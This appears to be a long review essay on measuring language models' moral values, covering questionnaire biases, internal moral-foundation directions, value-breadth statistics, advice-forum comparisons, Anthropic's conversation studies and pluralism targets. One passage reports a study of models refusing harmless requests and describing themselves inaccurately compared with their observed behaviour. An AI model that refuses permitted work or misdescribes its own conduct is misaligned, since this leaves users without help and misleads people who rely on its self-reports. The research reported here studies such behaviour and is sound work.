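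Meyer and colleagues tested only scales for personality and risk-taking, so it is an inference that this response bias affects models' moral scores to the same degree. But there are good reasons to expect it. The MFQ-2 has no reverse-keyed items, and models' answers in their study looked most consistent on scales of that kind, with reliability coefficients from .85 to .96. The consistency vanished on scales with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items. A high reliability coefficient for a model on the MFQ-2 would therefore not rule out this bias. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also found that yes-or-no moral verdicts from recent leading models still depended partly on the form of the question, to different degrees across models.

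Andersen and Dichas gave six language models their version of the MFQ-1, which contains two control items, one that an attentive respondent should rate low and one they should rate high. Three of the models failed this check: Qwen2.5-1.5B and two models specialized in Norwegian. They gave much the same answer whatever the item said, yet their average scores looked close to those of Norwegians. A fourth, Qwen3-8B, passed 99 percent of the time with the usual scale but 30 percent of the time when the researchers reversed the numbers, which suggests that it was responding to the digits more than to their meaning.

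Subtracting a model's average from each of its scores, as researchers sometimes do with nations, would not solve the problem. A model that answers 4 to everything would then score zero on every foundation, and so would a model that really weighed all six equally. Reverse-keyed items could distinguish the two, but good ones are hard to write. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for half of the items instead, which would be easier but which nobody has yet tested.

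### Would other tests work better?

Vignettes are one alternative, since some describe innocent acts and so reveal a model that calls everything wrong. José Luiz Nunes and colleagues gave both vignettes and questionnaires to Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 in 2024, and Kirgis reports that they found significant inconsistencies between the two tests. People's answers to the two can also differ, so the disagreement does not show which test is wrong. Vignettes also share a weakness with questionnaires, because rating an act from 0 to 4 is a different task from responding to someone who asks for help.

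Another reply is that psychologists wrote these tests for people. A model has no parents to obey and no country to defend, so some items may make little sense for it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) therefore uses 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. For about half of the agree-disagree items, agreeing lowered the score. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, and the answers yielded five highly reliable scales, including one for caution and one for wordiness.

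Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and people's ratings of its behavior was only .09, though wordiness was a partial exception at .40. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 or more, so noise in them does not explain the low average.

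The study covered 25 models, so its correlations are imprecise, and none of its five scales measures a moral foundation. But it makes it seem less likely that better-chosen questions would be enough, because a test can suit the models and give stable results while revealing little about what they do.

### Moral foundations inside the models

Researchers can also look inside a model instead of asking it questions. A model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, recorded these numbers while 14 versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral processed moral vignettes. To find a direction for care in a model's internal space, they averaged the numbers over the care vignettes and subtracted the average over other vignettes. They found directions for the other four original foundations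 in the same way.

The researchers then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. In all seven models that had not yet been trained as assistants, posts about a foundation lay further along its direction than other posts did. The models had therefore learned to distinguish the foundations just by predicting text. In the weakest cases, though, the direction separated the two groups of posts only a little better than chance.

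The researchers also changed a model's internal numbers while it answered the MFQ-2. Pushing them along the care direction raised the care score, and pushing them the opposite way lowered it. Scores followed this pattern in 68 of 70 cases across 14 models and five foundations.

Lin argues from measurement theory that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the test-taker and changes in it cause changes in the score. Yu and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence of both. However, a push that only made a model more inclined to agree would also raise its care score, because agreeing with an item always counts toward a higher score. The researchers partly answer this worry by showing that the same pushes shifted answers about politics and Schwartz's values in the directions that moral psychologists would expect.

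Even if the directions are genuine, they show that a model can distinguish the foundations but don't measure how much weight it gives them. A historian of religion may easily recognize appeals to purity without ever making one. Similarly, a model that learns to predict text written by priests, soldiers and union organizers needs to recognize all their values, regardless of which ones appear in its own answers.

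Yu and colleagues also take their results as support for descriptive pluralism over Schein and Gray's view that all moral judgment is about harm, but this argument is weak. The directions come from vignettes that psychologists wrote to differ by foundation, and a story about a disobedient daughter differs from one about a cheating student in subject as well as in the value at stake. Schein and Gray also expect people to see many kinds of harm, and a model could represent each kind separately. To test their view, researchers would have to remove everything a model represents about harm and check whether the directions for loyalty, authority and purity still affect its judgments.

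## Do language models invoke fewer values than people do?

A model that can distinguish appeals to purity from appeals to loyalty may still make neither when someone asks it for advice. To find out which values models invoke, researchers ask them open questions and count the values cited as reasons in the replies. They can then compare the range of values in those replies with the range in people's answers.

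### Measuring value breadth

Value breadth is how many distinct values a body of text invokes, and how evenly. Coverage, the percentage of values on a list that appear at least once, measures only the number. The share of all mentions that goes to the ten most common values measures how concentrated the text is. Normalized entropy reflects both number and evenness:

H = −Σ p ln p / ln K

Here p is a value's share of all mentions and K is the number of values on the list. H is 0 if every mention is of the same value and 1 if all K values are equally common.

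Suppose a researcher counts how often each of the six MFQ-2 foundations appears in readers' letters to an advice column and in the replies of two chatbots. Because there are only six foundations, the researcher's table gives the share of the two most common instead of the top ten.

| | Letters | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .30 | .60 | 0 |
| Equality | .20 | .25 | 0 |
| Proportionality | .15 | .10 | .05 |
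| Loyalty | .15 | .05 | .10 |
| Authority | .10 | 0 | .25 |
| Purity | .10 | 0 | .60 |
| Coverage | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Share of top two | .50 | .85 | .85 |
| Normalized entropy | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Distance from letters | 0 | .35 | .65 |

For the letters, −Σ p ln p is 1.71. Dividing by ln 6 (1.79) gives an H of 0.96. For Chatbot A, the sum is 1.03, so H is 0.58.

Chatbot B has the same entropy as Chatbot A, although B writes mostly about purity and A mostly about care. Entropy doesn't depend on which values are mentioned most, so a researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot resembles people also needs to measure its distance from the human distribution. The table gives this distance as half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. To match the letters, 35 percent of Chatbot A's mentions would have to move to other foundations, compared with 65 percent of Chatbot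 B's.

All these figures depend on which values are on the list. Coverage also depends on the amount of text, since a short reply has less room to mention different values.

### Sixty values on an advice forum

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with people on dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", the Reddit forum that Yudkin and colleagues also studied. They collected posts from the second half of 2024, along with comments that judged the poster and gave a reason. Models learn from Reddit and might recall the forum's verdicts, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral language. They asked it three times whether each retelling came from the forum and kept only the posts it never recognized, which were 7.2 percent of the total.

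This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. Ten models, including OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, then judged each dilemma as many times as people had. All ten are now several generations old.

The models' verdicts matched people's well where nearly everyone agreed. Where people were almost evenly split, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from OpenAI's models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. Even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

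Russo and colleagues compared the reasons using Value Kaleidoscope, a program that extracts values from text. It found 3,783 different expressions, such as "emotional well-being of your brother", which the researchers grouped by meaning into 60 values. The table shows the ten most common values for models and for people.

| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
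| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Harmony | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Integrity | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Justice | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Responsibility | 3.2% | Not in top ten |
| Freedom | Not in top ten | 2.1% |
| Total for own top ten | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Models and people share nine of their ten most common values, but models' mentions are more concentrated in their top ten. If all 60 values were equally common, any ten would make up 16.7 percent of mentions. The top ten make up about twice that share of people's mentions and almost five times that share of models' mentions.

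The binding foundations of loyalty, authority and purity are in neither the models' top ten values nor people's. So people also neglect them, at least on this forum, where most questions are about friends, partners and relatives. Respect and harmony may partly overlap with these foundations.

Average entropy was 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people, and the gap was wider for dilemmas that divided people. If the researchers divided by ln 60, as the formula requires for 60 values, a typical set of model answers to one dilemma was as varied as if it invoked six or seven values equally often, and a typical set of comments was as varied as if it invoked ten. The difference is real but much less dramatic than the one between 81.6 and 35.2 percent.

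The two results differ because Russo and colleagues calculated entropy separately for each dilemma, while the top-ten shares pool all dilemmas. The published shares imply a pooled entropy of about 0.9 or higher for people and at most about 0.7 for models. Some of this extra gap may come from small samples, since 32 comments cannot show every rare value. But the gap also suggests that people's reasons vary more from one dilemma to the next, while models give the same few reasons for very different problems.

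### Giving the model a profile of values

Russo and colleagues also tried to make the models' answers more varied with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. They estimated how often people invoke each value in dilemmas on a given topic, such as family or work. For topics with little data, the estimates stay closer to the average over all topics. Each time they queried a model, they drew a few values at random from the distribution for that topic, weighted them, and told the model to judge the dilemma by those weighted values.

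Suppose a man asks whether he was wrong to skip his cousin's wedding. In one run the model might get a profile of loyalty, harmony and honesty, and in another, autonomy and self-care. It would then probably condemn him in some runs and excuse him in others, as different commenters might.

Giving the models profiles of specific values reduced the average gap between their verdicts and people's to 8 percentage points, from 22 for the best method without profiles. The top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6 to 51.3 percent, and entropy rose from 0.46 to 0.52. Profiles based on six broad moral foundations brought no improvement, perhaps because "care" gives a model less guidance than "child welfare" does.

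These results show that models can argue from values they seldom invoke on their own, but not that the models became better at noticing which values matter, because the researchers supplied the values. The profiles also came from human comments in the same dataset, so they might work less well on new dilemmas. The man with the cousin would probably ask only once, so he would get advice based on one random draw, which might leave out the consideration that matters most in his case.

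### What Claude invokes in ordinary conversations

Russo and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict and a concise reason, but few people use a chatbot that way. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied real use in *Values in the Wild*. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, took a random sample of 700,000 of users' conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's reply depended mainly on interpretation rather than facts. Claude itself then labeled the values in each conversation, so that no employee had to read it.

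The researchers found 3,307 distinct values in Claude's replies. The number is this high mainly because they counted as a value any normative consideration that seems to influence a reply. "Clarity" and "thoroughness" both count, and "patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy" count as separate values. More than half of all mentions were of practical or intellectual values, not moral ones in the sense of moral foundations theory.

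Five values (helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness) made up nearly 24 percent of the mentions recorded for Claude. The five values that users expressed most often made up only about 8 percent of theirs, judging by the published frequencies. Huang and colleagues conclude that users express more diverse values than Claude does. However, they counted values that Claude's replies merely implied, whereas for privacy reasons they counted only the values that users stated outright. Claude's values may also have been more uniform because it was doing the same job in every conversation, while its users wanted everything from marketing copy to comfort.

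Claude's values varied with the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" was unusually common in discussions of controversial events. Three quarters of Claude's 3,307 values each appeared less than 0.04 percent of the time. Claude's range could therefore look narrow or broad depending on whether a researcher reported only the five most common values or only the total.

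Anthropic's follow-up study, *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026), merged the 3,307 values into 339 and had Claude mark each one as present or absent in 309,815 conversations. The sample drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages. The study then looked for values that tend to appear together and summarized the patterns as four scales: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity, and candor versus execution.

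With controls for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, Claude leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most toward rigor in English and Russian. Someone who asks in Hindi for feedback on a business plan may therefore come away with a better opinion of it than someone who asks in Russian. The differences between models were small compared with those between conversations. The largest average lean was Opus 4.7's toward caution, at 0.24 standard deviations.

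The four scales capture 15 percent of the variation in Claude's values. The other 85 percent could mean that Claude's replies vary in many independent ways, or that the labels contain a lot of noise. The scales measure which values a model favors rather than how many it invokes, so a model could move from rigor to warmth without invoking more or fewer values.

### Counting viewpoints instead of values

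Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) measured breadth in free text without a list of values in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*. For each book, a program sorted the sentences of 1,000 human reviews from Goodreads into clusters with similar content, such as complaints about a slow plot. The researchers then checked how many of these clusters appeared in reviews that models wrote. They also calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical.

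When asked simply for a review, a smaller version of Google's Gemini 2.5 covered 71.8 percent of the human clusters, and a smaller version of GPT-4.1 covered 41.4 percent. When each request described a different person for the model to play, coverage rose to 97.9 percent for Gemini and 65.5 percent for GPT-4.1. Gemini's divergence from the human distribution fell from 0.22 to 0.12. Gemini could then make nearly every point that people make, but still not in the same proportions.

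Majer and colleagues next grouped whole reviews by the combination of points they made, using five groups per book. Human reviews fell into 4.88 of the five groups on average, while Gemini's fell into only 1.64, even when it played different people. A model can thus mention every consideration that people mention and still combine them in much the same way each time. The same could easily happen with advice, although book reviews are not moral arguments. A hundred replies might all name loyalty, honesty and fairness, and all conclude that the asker should talk to her brother.

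In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models for solutions to climate change and compared each model with its own earlier version, from before its developer trained it to act as an assistant. This shows which topics the later training promotes or suppresses. But even a broad early version might be narrower than people are, so the method cannot replace a comparison with people.

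A model can also weigh fewer considerations than people do within a single decision. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a study in which Hadi Hosseini and colleagues at Penn State asked several chatbots to choose between two patients who needed the same kidney. They compared the choices with those people made in earlier studies. The chatbots tended to focus on one trait, such as drinking habits, while people balanced several. People often chose to flip a coin when they had that option, but the chatbots almost never did.

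### A crowd against one adviser

The result from the advice forum compares many people with a language model, which is more like an individual. Better software would not fix this weakness.

Suppose six friends each judge everything by a different single foundation. Each friend's entropy is 0, but if they all comment on the same dilemma, their comments together invoke six foundations equally, so the group's entropy is 1. Chatbot A, with an entropy of 0.58, invokes a narrower range of foundations than the group but a broader range than any person in it. If members contribute equally, a group's entropy is never lower than the average of its members' entropies, and it is higher the more they differ from one another.

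Russo and colleagues compared the verdicts of an average of 32 commenters with those of one model answering 32 times. Their counts of values appear to pool the answers of all ten models, which is somewhat fairer, but ten models trained on much the same text probably differ less than ten strangers do. The researchers also told models to answer as people of various ages and genders, but the resulting verdicts were no closer to people's than those the best models gave without such instructions.

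A fairer test of whether a model is narrow-minded would compare its answers to 50 dilemmas with one person's answers to the same 50. Nobody seems to have done this with values. The closest substitute is *MoReBench* (2025), a set of dilemmas written for testing models. Its developers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 for each dilemma. One criterion might be that an answer considers how a decision would affect a patient's family. A second expert checked each list. Another model judges which criteria an answer meets, and more important criteria count for more. On average, the 14 reasoning models tested identified only about half of the considerations the experts had listed.

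Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, objected that the experts had listed everything that might matter, while the models had written an answer. When Zhu and Lazar asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write lists too, their lists captured 84 to 89 percent of the content of the experts' lists, compared with 68 to 72 percent for the same models' ordinary answers. In a comparison with 11 models, considerations that only the model listed outnumbered those that only the expert listed by 2.26 to 1.

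So one model's list is usually broader than one person's. There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, captured 86 percent of the experts' content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, which suggests that the judging was lenient. GPT-5.4 helped to decide which considerations were unique, and its own lists scored best by far. Longer lists also have more room for unique items. Still, when models give narrow answers, they can probably produce the missing considerations but leave them out unless someone asks.

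The comparison with a crowd still matters because many people can ask the same chatbot for advice. If a thousand people with the same problem do so, they may all hear much the same opinion instead of the opinions of a thousand friends, even if the chatbot's opinion is more thoughtful than most of the friends' would have been.

### Do the measures favor one side?

Russo and colleagues' participants mostly wrote in English and commented on strangers' quarrels, presumably because they enjoy judging them, so they do not represent people in general. Comments from Cairo or Bhubaneswar might have put purity or duty in the top ten. The gap between the models and these participants remains, but 35.2 percent is not a fixed human standard.

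The conditions also differed. The commenters had read the original posts in full detail, while the models saw neutral retellings. The researchers also told the models, but not the commenters, to be concise and act as an "impartial moral evaluator." An instruction to be impartial could easily discourage appeals to values such as family loyalty. Some of the gap may therefore come from the retellings and the instructions.

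A language model extracted the values, and another, GPT-4o-mini, named the groups. People reviewed the results, and four of the five reviewers arrived at the same final list of 60. But the groups were not sharply separate, since even the best grouping scored only 0.09 on a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1. People's informal comments, full of jokes and half-sentences, may also be harder to classify than a model's tidy paragraphs. If errors scatter these comments over many rare values, people will appear to invoke a wider range of values than they do. The researchers' list of values that people invoked more than models did also includes "convenience" and "emotionality", which are hardly moral values.

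Errors could also make people look narrower. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) gave people summaries of 14 novels from different countries, translated into 14 languages, and asked them for the moral of the story. They collected 588 morals from people and 392 from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models then labeled every moral using Schwartz's ten values.

| Labels by | Human morals matching no value | Model morals matching no value |
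|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% |

One person summed up a Korean novel as "Fate always finds you." This is recognizable as a moral, but it is hard to say which of Schwartz's values it expresses. The models' morals about self-sacrifice or justice fit his list much more easily. If a researcher using GPT-4o's labels dropped the morals that match no value, they would lose more than a third of the morals people wrote but very few of the models', which would make people look less varied than they are.

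The two labelers disagree so much about human morals that neither percentage is very reliable. Wu and Piper also could have exaggerated the difference by removing about 12 percent of the human morals because they closely resembled the models' and might have come from a chatbot. But with either labeler, human morals were less likely than the models' to fit the list, and the models overused values that were already common among people, such as security and benevolence, and underused rarer ones, such as power and hedonism. Russo and colleagues found the same pattern of concentration using different texts, a different list and different labelers.

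In Anthropic's first study, human reviewers judged that the extracted values represented the conversation accurately 98.8 percent of the time. This check can show that Claude rarely invents a value, but it is weaker evidence of how many values Claude missed, which matters most for measuring breadth.

### What should a model's answers match?

None of this means that a model should invoke more values, because we can't judge whether it is too narrow without a target. A chatbot that added a sentence on each of the six foundations to every reply would have perfect coverage and an entropy close to 1, but its replies would be tiresome and often irrelevant.

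Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three in 2024, and Majer and colleagues summarize them. They can be illustrated with the woman who saw her brother take a phone and asks a chatbot what to tell the police.

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions acceptable in public debate.) The chatbot would explain the case for protecting her brother and the case for telling the truth.
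- **Steerable pluralism** means answering from a particular point of view on request. If she asked what a Confucian would say, the chatbot would reason from filial piety and not from individual rights.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70 percent of that population would tell the police, the chatbot would recommend it in about 70 percent of conversations.

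Each target needs its own measure. Coverage suits Overton pluralism, though one should measure it within a single reply if people ask only once. For distributional pluralism, one should measure how far the distribution of models' answers is from that of people's answers. For steerability, one should check whether the model reasons well from the view it was given. *MoReBench* tests this with 150 dilemmas and five ethical theories. Models averaged about 65 percent on utilitarian and Kantian reasoning, 58 percent on Aristotle's virtue ethics, and 57 percent on a theory that bases morality on bargaining between self-interested people. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of models and found that few tested steerability. Most compared models' answers with a supposedly correct one, which makes little sense where reasonable people disagree.

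Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues raised a more basic problem in *Nature* in 2026. Their argument is summarized by UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works. They distinguish moral performance, giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving those answers because of the considerations that matter. A model's training data may include the standard dilemmas and discussions of them, so a good answer may only repeat that material. They propose testing models on unfamiliar cases and changing one detail at a time. For example, a model's verdict on a lie should depend on whether the lie hides a surprise party, but not on whether someone tells it on a Monday.

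The same test would improve studies of value breadth. If a chatbot mentions loyalty when the thief is the woman's brother but not when he is a stranger, it is responding to a relevant fact. If it mentions loyalty in both cases, counting the values it mentions would overstate its breadth. Haas and colleagues also think that norms vary so much between cultures that testing may need a global effort to write separate evaluations for different cultures.

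### Should answers mirror human frequencies?

The case for mirroring is strongest when a model stands in for people. A social scientist who tries out a survey on a model wants it to give rare answers as often as people do. Another argument for mirroring is that if millions of people take advice from the same few models, a view held by 30 percent of the public could almost vanish from the advice they get. Reproducing human frequencies would prevent this without requiring a company to decide which views deserve to be included.

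But the company would still have to decide whose frequencies to use, such as those of Egyptians or the Irish. How common an argument is would also be a poor guide to whether a model should include it or leave it out, because people make mistakes. If a fifth of commenters blame a woman for her husband's violence, a model that matched them would do so in a fifth of its replies.

Training a model to match how often people give each answer may also have side effects. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the distribution of Americans' answers to opinion polls. On questions not used in training, the average distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. But after similar training on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, the model lost some of its creative ability. This was a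 single small model, so larger ones might lose less.

People also don't necessarily want models to reflect the full range of values that people invoke. Wu and Piper asked readers to choose between two morals for a story, and the readers consistently preferred GPT-4o's to those written by people, even though the models' morals were less varied. Readers who see one moral at a time can't tell that others are getting similar ones.

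The Overton target therefore seems better than the distributional one for advice, provided that it covers the considerations relevant to the case and not every value on a list. The woman whose brother took the phone should hear about loyalty because he is her brother, whether 5 or 50 percent of commenters would have mentioned it.
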